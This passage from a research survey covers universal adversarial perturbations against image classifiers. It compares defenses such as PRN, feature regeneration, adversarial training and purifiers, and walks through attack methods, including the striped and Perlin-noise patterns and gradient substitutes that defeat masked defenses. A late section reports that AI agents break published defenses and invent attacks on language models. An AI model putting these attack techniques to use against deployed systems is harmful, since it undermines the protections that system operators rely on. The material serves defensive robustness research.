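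## Do perturbations computed on an undefended model still fool a defended one?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker computed perturbations on the undefended classifier, often with the same algorithm that generated the defense's training examples. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the defense can also use a newer algorithm, a perturbation computed on another network, or a kind of pattern that tends to get past defenses.

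### New attack methods on the same network

Borkar and colleagues trained their feature regeneration units, which correct a classifier's inner features, only on perturbations from the original image-by-image algorithm. The PRN, the cleaning network in front of the classifier, was trained similarly. Borkar and colleagues then tested several defenses against six other attack methods, computing each perturbation on the undefended network. Two methods train a generator network, two need no images ("data-free"), one uses the Jacobian of a hidden layer, and one uses gradient ascent on the average loss. The table gives restoration accuracy, with the baseline in the "No defense" column.

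| Network and attack | No defense | PRN | Pixel deflection | Guided denoiser | Standard adversarial training | Feature denoising | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, data-free | 0.645 | 0.729 | 0.847 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.941 |
| CaffeNet, generator | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.767 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.840 |
| CaffeNet, Jacobian | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.871 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.914 |
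| ResNet-152, generator | 0.640 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.663 | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-152, data-free | 0.726 | 0.777 | 0.807 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.813 | 0.914 |
| ResNet-152, gradient ascent | 0.671 | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.775 | 0.815 | 0.976 |

On CaffeNet, the PRN scored 0.936 against the original algorithm but 0.660 against the generator, slightly worse than no defense. The Jacobian attack is weak and leaves undefended CaffeNet with about 36% accuracy, but adding the PRN lowered this to about 26%, assuming the PRN did no harm to clean images. The PRN probably alters the attack's unfamiliar texture in a way that adds to the damage.

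Pixel deflection, which needs no training perturbations, beat the PRN in all six tests. The guided denoiser did well against gradient ascent, which resembles the image-specific attacks it was built for, but hardly helped against the generator.

Feature regeneration scored highest against every attack, although some of the new methods weakened it considerably. On CaffeNet, its score of 0.840 against the generator corresponds to about 39% accuracy under attack. The undefended network had half that, 19%, but regeneration had achieved 54% against the original algorithm.

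### Why adversarial training always scores about 0.78

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 had a restoration accuracy of 0.775 to 0.777 against the three new attacks and 0.778 against the original one. These attacks vary in strength, leaving the undefended network with 22% to 36% accuracy. If they were fooling the adversarially trained network, its scores should vary too, but a difference of 0.002 in restoration accuracy corresponds to only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

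As with feature denoising, the low score more likely reflects the defended network's lower accuracy on clean images. The formula divides by the undefended network's clean accuracy, so a defended network that classified 61% of images correctly with or without the perturbation would score only 0.61 / 0.79, or 0.77.

*Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019) provides the missing measurement, a clean accuracy of 59.1% for a PGD-trained ImageNet network, apparently the same public model. At that accuracy, the score would be 0.75 with no fooling. The scores from Borkar and colleagues are slightly higher, so the two teams must have used different test images or image preparation. Even so, the comparison suggests that the perturbations had little effect.

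Adversarial training thus seems to have resisted these static attacks almost completely, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 18 points. Regeneration was still more accurate on the perturbed images. Even in its worst result on ResNet-152, a score of 0.914, it classified about 65% of them correctly, compared with about 61% for adversarial training.

### Defenses and perturbations from other networks

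Akhtar and colleagues tested whether a PRN trained for one classifier could protect another. They computed the perturbations on the classifier under attack, so only the defense came from elsewhere. These are the restoration scores for perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of 10:

| PRN trained for | Protecting VGG-F | Protecting CaffeNet | Protecting GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 90.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
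| CaffeNet | 86.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.1% | 69.3% | 95.6% |

VGG-F and CaffeNet could use each other's PRNs with a modest loss. The two networks are built similarly, with eight layers and large filters in the first. GoogLeNet has 22 layers and a quite different structure, and its PRN restored much less on the other two. Its 69.3% on CaffeNet is only about ten points above the floor.

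Akhtar and colleagues had expected similar architectures to do best. They conjecture that the PRN generalizes across networks because universal perturbations do. If two networks respond to similar textures, attacks on them should produce similar patterns, and a PRN trained on one set of patterns will recognize much of the other.

Differences in perturbation strength can't fully explain GoogLeNet's results. Its ℓ∞ perturbations are fainter than those of the other two networks, which might have made its PRN less effective against stronger ones. But the PRN also did poorly on CaffeNet, at 72.0%, when all the perturbations had the same ℓ2 norm of 2,000.

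Borkar and colleagues instead left each defense on its own network and attacked it with perturbations computed on other networks. Without a defense, perturbations again transferred best between similar networks. CaffeNet's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.8% under a perturbation from VGG-F, but only to 43.1% under one from VGG-16. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how much of the lost accuracy was recovered by feature regeneration.

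| Defended network | Pattern from CaffeNet | From VGG-F | From GoogLeNet | From VGG-16 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 95% | 85% | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| VGG-F | 90% | 92% | 71% | 45% | 55% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 78% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| VGG-16 | 49% | 50% | 77% | 93% | 74% |
| ResNet-152 | 63% | 67% | 79% | 84% | 94% |

Regeneration worked best against perturbations computed on the network it was defending, the kind it had trained on. CaffeNet and VGG-F also resisted each other's perturbations well. The three deeper networks resisted one another's perturbations better than VGG-16 and ResNet-152 resisted those from CaffeNet and VGG-F.

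The defense can change which perturbation lowers accuracy most. Undefended CaffeNet is by far the most vulnerable to its own perturbation, which cuts its accuracy to 10.9%. With regeneration, its accuracy is 54.2% under its own perturbation but 45.7% under the one from VGG-16. Testing the defended network only with CaffeNet's own perturbation would therefore overestimate its accuracy under static attack by more than eight points.

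These tests used the original algorithm, and newer algorithms produce perturbations that transfer better. A perturbation computed on GoogLeNet with the 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues changed between 57% and 81% of the labels on four other networks, compared with at most 46.2% in the 2016 tests. Its perturbations computed on ViT-B, a vision transformer, changed an average of 54.6% of labels on five convolutional networks. None of these target networks had a defense.

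Work from 2026 on image-specific perturbations found similar results for attacks but more hopeful ones for defenses. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations computed for one ResNet-18 transferred much better to other ResNets than to vision transformers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that a purifier fine-tuned with one classifier also protected two others without retraining. One was a larger version of the original classifier, but the other was a ResNet-50.

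### Striped patterns

Li and colleagues designed a universal perturbation to transfer to defended networks. They had noticed that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks look coarser than those computed on ordinary networks, because neighboring pixels tend to change together. They therefore used an ordinary network, Inception-v3, to produce a perturbation with this coarse structure.

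Their method passes the gradient g for each image through a small trainable module before taking its sign:

v = ε · sign( g + RN(conv(g)) )

Here conv mixes the three color channels, and RN, or "region norm", works on one region of the image at a time. By default, each column of pixels is a region. For region k, it computes:

output = γₖ · (value − region mean) / (region standard deviation) + βₖ

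The module learns γₖ, βₖ and the color mixing by maximizing Inception-v3's loss. It has only 12 + 2K adjustable numbers for K regions, too few to adapt to each of 5,000 training images, so it learned to give nearly the same output for every input. With four training images, its output still depended on the input. Li and colleagues then feed the module a gradient of zeros to obtain one fixed pattern, which consists of vertical colored stripes because every pixel in a column receives the same change. The network often misclassifies the striped images as harps, window screens or theater curtains.

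The table shows how many percentage points each perturbation adds to the error rates of nine defended classifiers. All the perturbations were computed on an undefended Inception-v3.

| Defense | Clean error | Original algorithm, size 16 | Stripes, size 16 | Stripes, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance minimization | 37.4% | 4.8 | 33.0 | 56.9 |
| Guided denoiser | 18.6% | 1.9 | 26.8 | 57.5 |
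| Random resizing and padding | 19.9% | 2.4 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception-v3 (first version) | 25.0% | 1.0 | 32.5 | 60.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception-v3 (second version) | 24.5% | 1.8 | 31.6 | 58.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 21.3% | 1.9 | 24.6 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.6% | 8.0 | 17.8 | 39.4 |
| PGD training | 40.9% | 0.0 | 2.4 | 25.8 |
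| Feature denoising | 35.1% | −0.1 | 2.4 | 24.5 |

At size 16, the stripes raised the error rate by 21.6 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the original algorithm and 12.0 for the best image-specific attack in the comparison. But the stripes added only 2.4 points against PGD training and feature denoising, while they added an average of 27.1 against the other seven defenses.

The two groups probably trained on different kinds of patterns. Ensemble adversarial training adds perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, and these perturbations are usually fine-grained. PGD training computes perturbations on the network being trained, so they should come to include coarse patterns as that network becomes more robust.

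Much of the effect comes from the stripes' shape. When Li and colleagues gave each region a random change of +16 or −16, without optimization, the error rate of the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 rose by 14.0 points, compared with 24.6 for their full method. They didn't report results at the usual limit of 10.

### Patterns from computer graphics

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used patterns that require no gradients from any network. One kind starts from Perlin noise, a smooth random texture S. A sine function then turns the texture into bands:

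pattern = sin( 2π · φ · S(x, y) )

where a larger φ gives thinner bands. Three other settings control the horizontal and vertical scale of the texture and its amount of detail. The attacker can draw these four settings at random or try several combinations and keep the one that causes the most errors.

The researchers generated 1,000 Perlin patterns of size 16 and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images. On undefended Inception-v3, the median pattern caused an error rate of 57.7%, compared with 27.0% for random pixel noise. One of the strongest patterns gave these results across five networks:

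| Network | Clean error | Error with the Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 20.1% | 45.9% |

The last two networks have the same architecture and the same clean error rate, so they show the effect of the defense most directly. Ensemble adversarial training reduced the added errors by about a third, from 38.1 to 25.8 points.

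Coarse patterns again did comparatively well against the defended network. For Gabor noise, another texture with adjustable bands, the correlation between band width and the network's error rate was 0.90. Co and colleagues suggest that the defense had trained mostly on fine-grained perturbations. They also acknowledge that coarse patterns tend to be more visible than fine ones with the same perturbation budget.

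### What low transfer leaves untested

Recent transfer tests against defended classifiers mostly use image-specific perturbations, and their results depend on the kind of adversarial training. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), the Admix attack, with perturbations computed on ResNet-50, succeeded on 74.6% of images against ordinary Inception-v3 and on 52.3% and 50.0% against two versions with ensemble adversarial training. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a competition-winning transfer attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%).

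The size of the perturbation also matters. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, uses a perturbation budget of 16 for tests that include adversarial training and DiffPure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that a budget this large can overstate transfer, because the distortion alone may cause errors. In its tests, the best transfer attack from ResNet-50 to three other undefended networks had an average success rate of 71.9% with a budget of 16 and 14.3% with a budget of 4.

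They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using 500 images that both classified correctly. With a budget of 4, PGD perturbations computed on the ordinary network succeeded against the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, while those computed on the adversarially trained network itself succeeded on 32.2%.

Low transfer is reassuring only if the attacker has access to nothing but undefended networks. Adversarial training changes which perturbations work as well as how many do, so the defended network may still have many weaknesses of its own. A static test can't find perturbations that fool only the defended network.

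An attacker without access to a defended network can find some perturbations that fool it by computing them on another defended network. In the same experiments, perturbations from three adversarially trained networks with other architectures succeeded on 6.8% to 7.4% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. These rates are low, but far above the 0.4% from an undefended ResNet-50.

Borkar and colleagues computed universal perturbations on CaffeNet and ResNet-152, both defended with feature regeneration, and tested them on three other networks with the same defense. Restoration accuracy stayed between 0.889 and 0.963, and they concluded that the defense prevents transfer. But in five of the six pairings, the perturbation lowered accuracy more than one computed on the undefended version of the same source network. Defended VGG-F was about 48% accurate under a perturbation from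 defended CaffeNet, compared with 55.6% under one from undefended CaffeNet.

Purifiers did much worse in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. The attacker computed image-specific perturbations of size 4 through a fast diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, including JPEG, simple filters and DiffPure, where they succeeded on an average of 80.4% of images. The attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifiers, which made the task easier, but did not need to know which purifier the defender used.

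## Which defenses survive an attacker who knows them?

An attacker who has a copy of the defended system doesn't need to rely on transfer. If a cleaning stage g sits in front of the classifier f, the search becomes:

maximize over v: (1/N) Σ L( f(g(xᵢ + v)), yᵢ ), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

A static attack leaves out g. The tests of universal and shared adversarial training were already adaptive, because they used the retrained weights.

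An adaptive attacker can also use any static perturbation, so accuracy under the best adaptive attack can't be higher than accuracy under any static perturbation of the same size. If a test shows higher accuracy under the adaptive attack, as some published results do, that attack was too weak to measure the defense.

### How a gradient can mislead the attacker

Researchers rarely consider breaking one defense a contribution, so attack papers tend to break several at once. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017, Athalye and colleagues broke eight defenses in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

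Defenses often fail this way because they hide or distort the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a cleaner rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 105 and 106 both become 96, so the gradient is zero. But adding 10 to 105 gives 115, which rounds to 128. The perturbation changes the classifier's input by 32, which an attacker could not have predicted from the gradient.

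Athalye and colleagues proposed a way around this. The attacker runs the real defense on the image but computes the gradient as if the defense were a similar, smoother function. The simplest substitute for the cleaner returns the image unchanged. A more elaborate one is a neural network trained to imitate the cleaner. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

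A universal attack already averages gradients over a batch of images, which should cancel some of the noise that a randomized defense adds. Averaging doesn't help when the gradient is zero or consistently points the wrong way.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked it with image-specific perturbations of size 4, using ten PGD steps.

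| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| Static, ignoring the compressor | 48.8% |
| Adaptive, with the compressor's own gradients | 78.8% |
| Adaptive, assuming the compressor changes nothing | 10.9% |
| Adaptive, with gradients from an imitation network | 1.0% |

A tester who used only the compressor's own gradients would have reported a perfect defense. The tester could have caught the mistake by comparing this result with the static attack, which did far more damage even though it used less knowledge of the defense.

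Two other checks revealed the problem. When Räber and colleagues replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, the attack worked about as well as before. When they raised the budget from 2 to 16, accuracy fell by only about one point, even with 400 steps. A working attack should do much more damage with eight times the budget.

### Breaking the PRN

An attacker needs none of these tricks against the PRN, because it consists of ordinary convolutional layers with usable gradients. Borkar and colleagues ran the original image-by-image algorithm on CaffeNet with the PRN in front of it, using a budget of 10 and aiming to change 85% of labels.

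Against the PRN, the attack reached a fooling ratio of 87%. On CaffeNet with no defense, it exceeded the 85% target in fewer than two passes over its images and ended at 90%. The PRN therefore lowered the fooling ratio by only about three percentage points.

In 2018, Mummadi and colleagues objected that both the PRN and the detector TwinNet assume an attacker who is unaware of the defense.

Akhtar and colleagues had argued that the defender can counter such an attack by keeping the PRN secret, and that stronger perturbations are easier for the detector to find.

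### Would secrecy protect the PRN?

Keeping the PRN secret blocks the exact attack above, which needs the PRN's weights. A PRN is also easier to keep secret than a retrained classifier, because it is a separate component that the defender can add to a public network.

However, the attacker could train a substitute for the defense. The training method is public and requires only the classifier, a collection of images and some universal perturbations, which anyone able to mount a static attack already has. The substitute would have different weights, but it would have learned to remove similar patterns from images for the same classifier, so a perturbation computed through it might well defeat the original defense.

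Nobody seems to have published this test on a PRN, and the closest evidence is mixed. Perturbations that Borkar and colleagues computed on networks with feature regeneration transferred poorly to other networks with the same defense. But their attacker didn't have the target classifier, which an attacker facing a secret PRN may have. In the transfer tests on purifiers, where the attacker had the exact classifier, image-specific perturbations computed through one purifier usually defeated others.

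An attacker who can submit images and see the results may not need a substitute. Carlini and colleagues note that searches without gradients can break many defenses. The attacker could also compute gradients by assuming that the PRN changes nothing, which should be a good approximation because the PRN changes most images only slightly.

Keeping the defense secret also does not protect against the static perturbations that already defeat the PRN, such as those made by a generator or those of size 15.

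### Would the detector catch a stronger perturbation?

The answer about detection can be checked with larger perturbations. Borkar and colleagues tested the PRN on CaffeNet with and without its detector, using static perturbations and measuring restoration accuracy.

| Perturbation size | No defense | PRN alone | PRN with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| 15 | 0.543 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
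| 20 | 0.525 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| 25 | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.526 |

The detector improved the score slightly at size 10 and hardly at all above that. It probably still flagged most of the larger perturbations, as Akhtar and colleagues expected. If it had missed them, the perturbed images would have gone straight to the classifier, and the score at size 15 would have been close to the undefended 0.543.

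Detection made no difference because flagged images go through the PRN, so even with a perfect detector, the defense can't do better on perturbed images than the PRN alone. If a perturbation was computed through the PRN, detection would help the attacker by sending the image to the component the perturbation is designed to defeat.

Rejecting flagged images would avoid this problem. But the attacker in the PRN test kept to size 10, so the stronger perturbation was more effective but no larger. Borkar and colleagues sent gradients through the PRN but not the detector, so it is unknown whether the detector would flag such a perturbation. The attacker could also add a penalty for being detected, as Co and colleagues did with some success against HyperNeuron.

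### Feature regeneration after retraining

Borkar and colleagues ran the same attack on their own defense, feature regeneration, again on CaffeNet with a budget of 10. The fooling ratio never rose above 0.42, even after 600 passes. But before this test, they had trained the regeneration units further on perturbations computed against the defended network.

The PRN did not get this extra training, so 0.87 and 0.42 are not an equal comparison. The paper doesn't give the fooling ratio for regeneration before the retraining, and a retrained PRN might also have done better. We therefore don't know how much of the difference comes from correcting features instead of pixels.

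A fooling ratio of 0.42 still means a substantial loss of accuracy. The defended CaffeNet classifies about 56% of clean images correctly. If the perturbation changes correct and incorrect labels equally often, accuracy falls to about 32%, compared with 54% in the static test.

Still, the result is much better than the fooling ratio of at least 76% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found after fine-tuning VGG-F on ten stored perturbations. Borkar and colleagues started with 2,000 synthetic perturbations, trained on all of ImageNet and added new layers to the network. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

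The attack ran long enough that the original algorithm probably wouldn't have succeeded with a little more time. A different algorithm might do better, because the units had trained on perturbations from the same algorithm that was used in the test.

### Comparing defenses on ResNet-152

Borkar and colleagues switched to gradient ascent for ResNet-152 and compared several defenses at a budget of 10. They again retrained their own defense on attacks against itself. The table's last column takes each defense's lowest static restoration score from their tests with several attack methods and converts it to accuracy. It shows a range or an upper limit where the defense's clean accuracy is uncertain.

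| Defense | Reported accuracy, adaptive attack | Accuracy under the worst static perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 22% |
| Feature regeneration | 73.1% | 65%, before retraining |
| Shared adversarial training | 72.7% | not tested |
| Guided denoiser | 68.9% | 26% to 31% |
| Feature denoising | 64.1% | at most 64% |
| Standard adversarial training | 63.5% | at most 61% |

Several of these figures don't measure what they seem to, so feature regeneration's small lead over the other defenses may not be real.

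The guided denoiser fails the check. Its reported accuracy is 68.9% under an attack with full knowledge, but a generator's static perturbation had already reduced its accuracy to 31% or less. An attacker who knew the defense could have used that perturbation, so the adaptive attack must have missed much stronger ones, and 68.9% greatly overstates the denoiser's robustness.

The 72.7% for shared adversarial training doesn't belong in the comparison. Borkar and colleagues had no public code to test, so they took the number from another paper. It matches the 72.74% that Mummadi and colleagues report for a different network, a wide residual network, on 200 ImageNet categories, but that is accuracy on clean images. Mummadi and colleagues give no accuracy under attack at size 10.

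The 63.5% figure for standard adversarial training may come from the same column of Mummadi and colleagues' table, which lists a clean accuracy of 63.51% for standard training. The match could be a coincidence, since Borkar and colleagues identify only the shared-training figure as borrowed. But 63.5% is also higher than the network's accuracy under static perturbations, and a strong adaptive attack should lower accuracy at least as much as those do. The figure is therefore poor evidence about adversarial training, whether or not it was borrowed.

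Feature denoising provides better evidence because it also trains the whole network on image-specific perturbations. Its 64.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack is consistent with its static results. Li and colleagues measured 64.9% accuracy on clean images for what appears to be the same model, so the adaptive attack lowered accuracy by about one point. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments in which PGD training gave strong protection. However, the undefended ResNet-152 is about 14 points more accurate on clean images.

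Feature regeneration's lead over feature denoising may also be smaller than nine points. Before feature regeneration was retrained, a static perturbation from a data-free method cut its accuracy to about 65%, nearly the same as feature denoising's. The retrained version may resist that perturbation better, but the paper reports its results only against the gradient attack. Feature regeneration keeps its advantage on clean images.

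The gradient attack was probably weak. It left the undefended ResNet-152 with 27.0% accuracy, while Shafahi and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet-101 to 7.2% with the same budget. Borkar and colleagues followed the attack settings of Mummadi and colleagues, who used 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. An attack with hundreds of steps could lower all the results.

### Democratic Training after a new attack

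When Sun and colleagues attacked six of their repaired networks again, they kept the settings and target labels of the original attack.

| Network | Accuracy, old perturbations | Accuracy, new perturbations | Targeted success, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.7% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 43.1% | 34.4% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 54.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
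| MobileNet, sign language | 89.4% | 65.5% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 | 71.5% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT | 78.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% |

The additional loss of accuracy ranged from about six points on GoogLeNet to 33 on ShuffleNetV2, so the average of 48.6% hides large differences.

They also tried two other attacks on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Gradient ascent left 48.7% accuracy and produced the target label on 16.5% of images. A generator left slightly more than 50% accuracy and produced the target label on only 1.1%. The methods' similar results make it less likely that a single badly tuned attack explains the finding.

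The attack that keeps a late layer's entropy high adds little to this evidence, because the researchers seem to have computed it on the weights from before the repair. With the entropy term switched off, it is just the ordinary attack, so on the repaired weights it should have matched the 11.5% in the table. Instead it succeeded on 0.1% of images. The test is therefore probably static, and it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that an attacker who knows how the defense works can't bypass it.

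All of the new attacks targeted a particular label. Sun and colleagues tested untargeted perturbations only in static form. An untargeted attack on the repaired weights would probably lower accuracy further, because any wrong label would count as a success.

### Attacks on purifiers

The recent adaptive attacks on purifiers use image-specific perturbations. They still help to show whether a purifier removes perturbations or only hides the gradient.

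JPEG compression does not survive an attacker who knows about it. In experiments by Räber and colleagues, a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression classified 70.3% of clean images correctly. With a budget of 4, ten PGD steps through an imitation network cut this to 5.2%. Using a smooth version of JPEG that supplies usable gradients, the attack cut accuracy to 0.3% after 400 steps.

Compressors that produce realistic images did better. One such model, CRDR, has a setting that controls how much plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, it invents to replace what compression removed. These are the results for a budget of 4, with gradients taken through the compressor:

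| PGD steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Räber and colleagues argue that realism makes the system harder to attack because it keeps the reconstruction similar to natural photographs. The high-realism version starts 16 points ahead on clean images, but it also keeps a larger share of its accuracy under attack. A ten-step test is too short for either version, because in longer attacks the low-realism version loses most of the accuracy it still had at ten steps, and the high-realism version loses almost half.

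The diffusion purifier DiffPure fell from 75.5% accuracy on clean images to 38.7% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4. A later diffusion purifier by Lee and Kim fell from 66.2% to 42.2%. In their own small test, Räber and colleagues attacked Lee and Kim's purifier with a budget of 8, and it kept about 20% accuracy. Longer attacks might lower all of these accuracies under attack.

The main obstacle is computing time. Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card. A universal attack that makes ten passes over 5,000 images would process 50,000, taking at least 500 hours, or about three weeks. This delay doesn't make the classifier robust, since an attacker needs to compute the pattern only once.

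Purifiers may still do relatively well against universal attacks. Räber and colleagues found that perturbations that still work after passing through their compressors tend to follow the edges of objects in the image, which a universal perturbation can't do. Nobody in these studies computed a universal perturbation through a realistic compressor or a diffusion model, so this advantage is a guess.

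A purifier can also interfere with another defense. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained models, it reduced the accuracy of every one.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive tests take expert work, which helps explain why so many defenses have been tested only against their designers' attacks. Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent receives a defense's paper and code and must write a program that produces images that fool the defense. The tester can easily verify success by measuring the defense's accuracy on those images.

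From a search of about 612,000 papers, the team selected 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team also added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which had rewritten published methods in simple, readable code.

In March 2025, the agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. Another agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. Messy research code caused much of the difficulty. Giving the models a paper that described a successful attack did not help much.

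An ensemble of later agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the course versions. Today's models are much stronger than any of these, so the current rates are probably higher. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they found new algorithms that outperformed existing attacks on language models.

Such agents could fill many of the gaps in the evidence on universal perturbations. The original code for feature regeneration and Democratic Training is public, so an agent could rerun the attacks with more steps, try substitute gradients, and add every known static perturbation as a starting point. Failing to break a defense would still prove little, because the agent might have missed a better attack.

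### The strongest attacks so far

For each defense, the table lists the most damaging universal attacks it was tested against. The perturbation size is 10 unless otherwise noted.

| Defense | Strongest attack tried | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on stored perturbations | Adaptive, on VGG-F | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its designers | At least 76% of labels changed |
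| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive, size 8 | Shafahi and colleagues | 86.1% accuracy, from 87.3% clean |
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive, size 16, probably a much longer attack | Pérolat and colleagues | No protection |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | Adaptive, on ResNet-152 | Borkar and colleagues | 64.1% accuracy, from about 65% clean |
| Universal adversarial training | Adaptive, on AlexNet | Shafahi and colleagues, its designers | 42.0% accuracy, from 49.5% clean |
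| Shared adversarial training | Adaptive, on 200 ImageNet categories | Mummadi and colleagues, its designers | Size 25.6 needed for 75% errors, up from 8.4 |
| PRN | Adaptive, on CaffeNet | Borkar and colleagues | 87% of labels changed |
| Guided denoiser | Static, from a generator, on ResNet-152 | Borkar and colleagues | 26% to 31% accuracy |
| DiffPure | Static, on five ImageNet networks | Zhang and colleagues | 39.7% of labels changed, some probably by DiffPure itself |
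| Feature regeneration, retrained | Adaptive, on CaffeNet | Borkar and colleagues, its designers | 42% of labels changed |
| Democratic Training | Adaptive and targeted, on six networks | Sun and colleagues, its designers | 48.6% accuracy on average |
| HyperNeuron | Adaptive, on ResNet-50 | Co and colleagues, its designers | Attack regained 53% of its usual success |
| TwinNet | Static, on ten ImageNet categories | Ruan and Dai, its designers | 27% of perturbed images missed on average |

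## Can robustness to universal perturbations be proved?

A certificate is a proof that a network's accuracy can't fall below a certain value under any perturbation within a given budget, no matter what the attacker knows or how long they search. Testing with adaptive attacks can't give this guarantee, because a stronger attack within the budget might exist.

Attacks give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. If the strongest known attack leaves 60% accuracy and a certificate guarantees 40%, the true worst case is between 40% and 60%. A low certified accuracy may only mean that the proof method was too crude.

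### Bounding the output of a network

The proofs use margins, where a margin is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for a particular wrong label. The network classifies an image correctly if all of the image's margins are positive. Finding the smallest possible margin exactly is NP-hard even for one image and a small network, so verifiers compute a simpler lower bound on it.

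The difficulty comes from the activation functions. The most common, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone. Suppose that, across all allowed perturbations, a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3. The ReLU output bends at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.75 · (z + 1), and the lower is α · z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

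Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear lower bound on each margin. For image i, wrong label j and perturbation v:

margin(i, j) ≥ a(i, j) · v + b(i, j), whenever ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

The lines leave some slack at every neuron, and the slack accumulates, so the bounds tend to become looser as the network or the perturbation budget grows.

### Why separate certificates are too pessimistic

The simplest certificate checks each image separately. The worst perturbation lowers the linear bound by ε times the sum of the absolute values in a(i, j), and if the bound stays positive for every wrong label, the image is safe. The share of safe images is also a valid certificate against universal perturbations, because a universal attacker can't do more damage than an image-specific one.

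However, this method lets each image have its own worst perturbation. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount v between −1 and 1, and each of two images has a single wrong label:

- Image A: margin ≥ 0.5 + v
- Image B: margin ≥ 0.5 − v

Either margin could fall to −0.5, so certifying the images separately can't guarantee accuracy above 0%. But A is at risk only when v is negative, and B only when v is positive. The two bounds always add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and the network classifies that image correctly. A joint certificate can therefore guarantee 50% accuracy.

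### One optimization over a batch

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, presented the first method for certifying a batch jointly. They compute the linear bounds for each image in the batch, with the same v in all of them, and then solve:

minimize over v: (1/n) Σ q(i), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here q(i) is 1 if all the lower bounds for image i are positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the share of images that the bounds prove robust to the worst single pattern.

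This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it and prove that no other v gives a lower value. With ten categories, each image needs ten yes-or-no variables, one for q(i) and nine to identify the wrong label with the smallest bound, so 100 images need 1,000. An exact description of the network could need one for each ReLU on each image, as Banerjee, Xu and Singh explain in *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*. With 5,000 ReLUs, that would be 500,000 variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

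Zeng and colleagues certified batches of 100 images and averaged the results over three runs. Budgets are on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset, network and training | Budget | Certified separately | Certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Conv-small, ordinary | 8 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, ordinary | 8 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, Conv-4-layer, PGD | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
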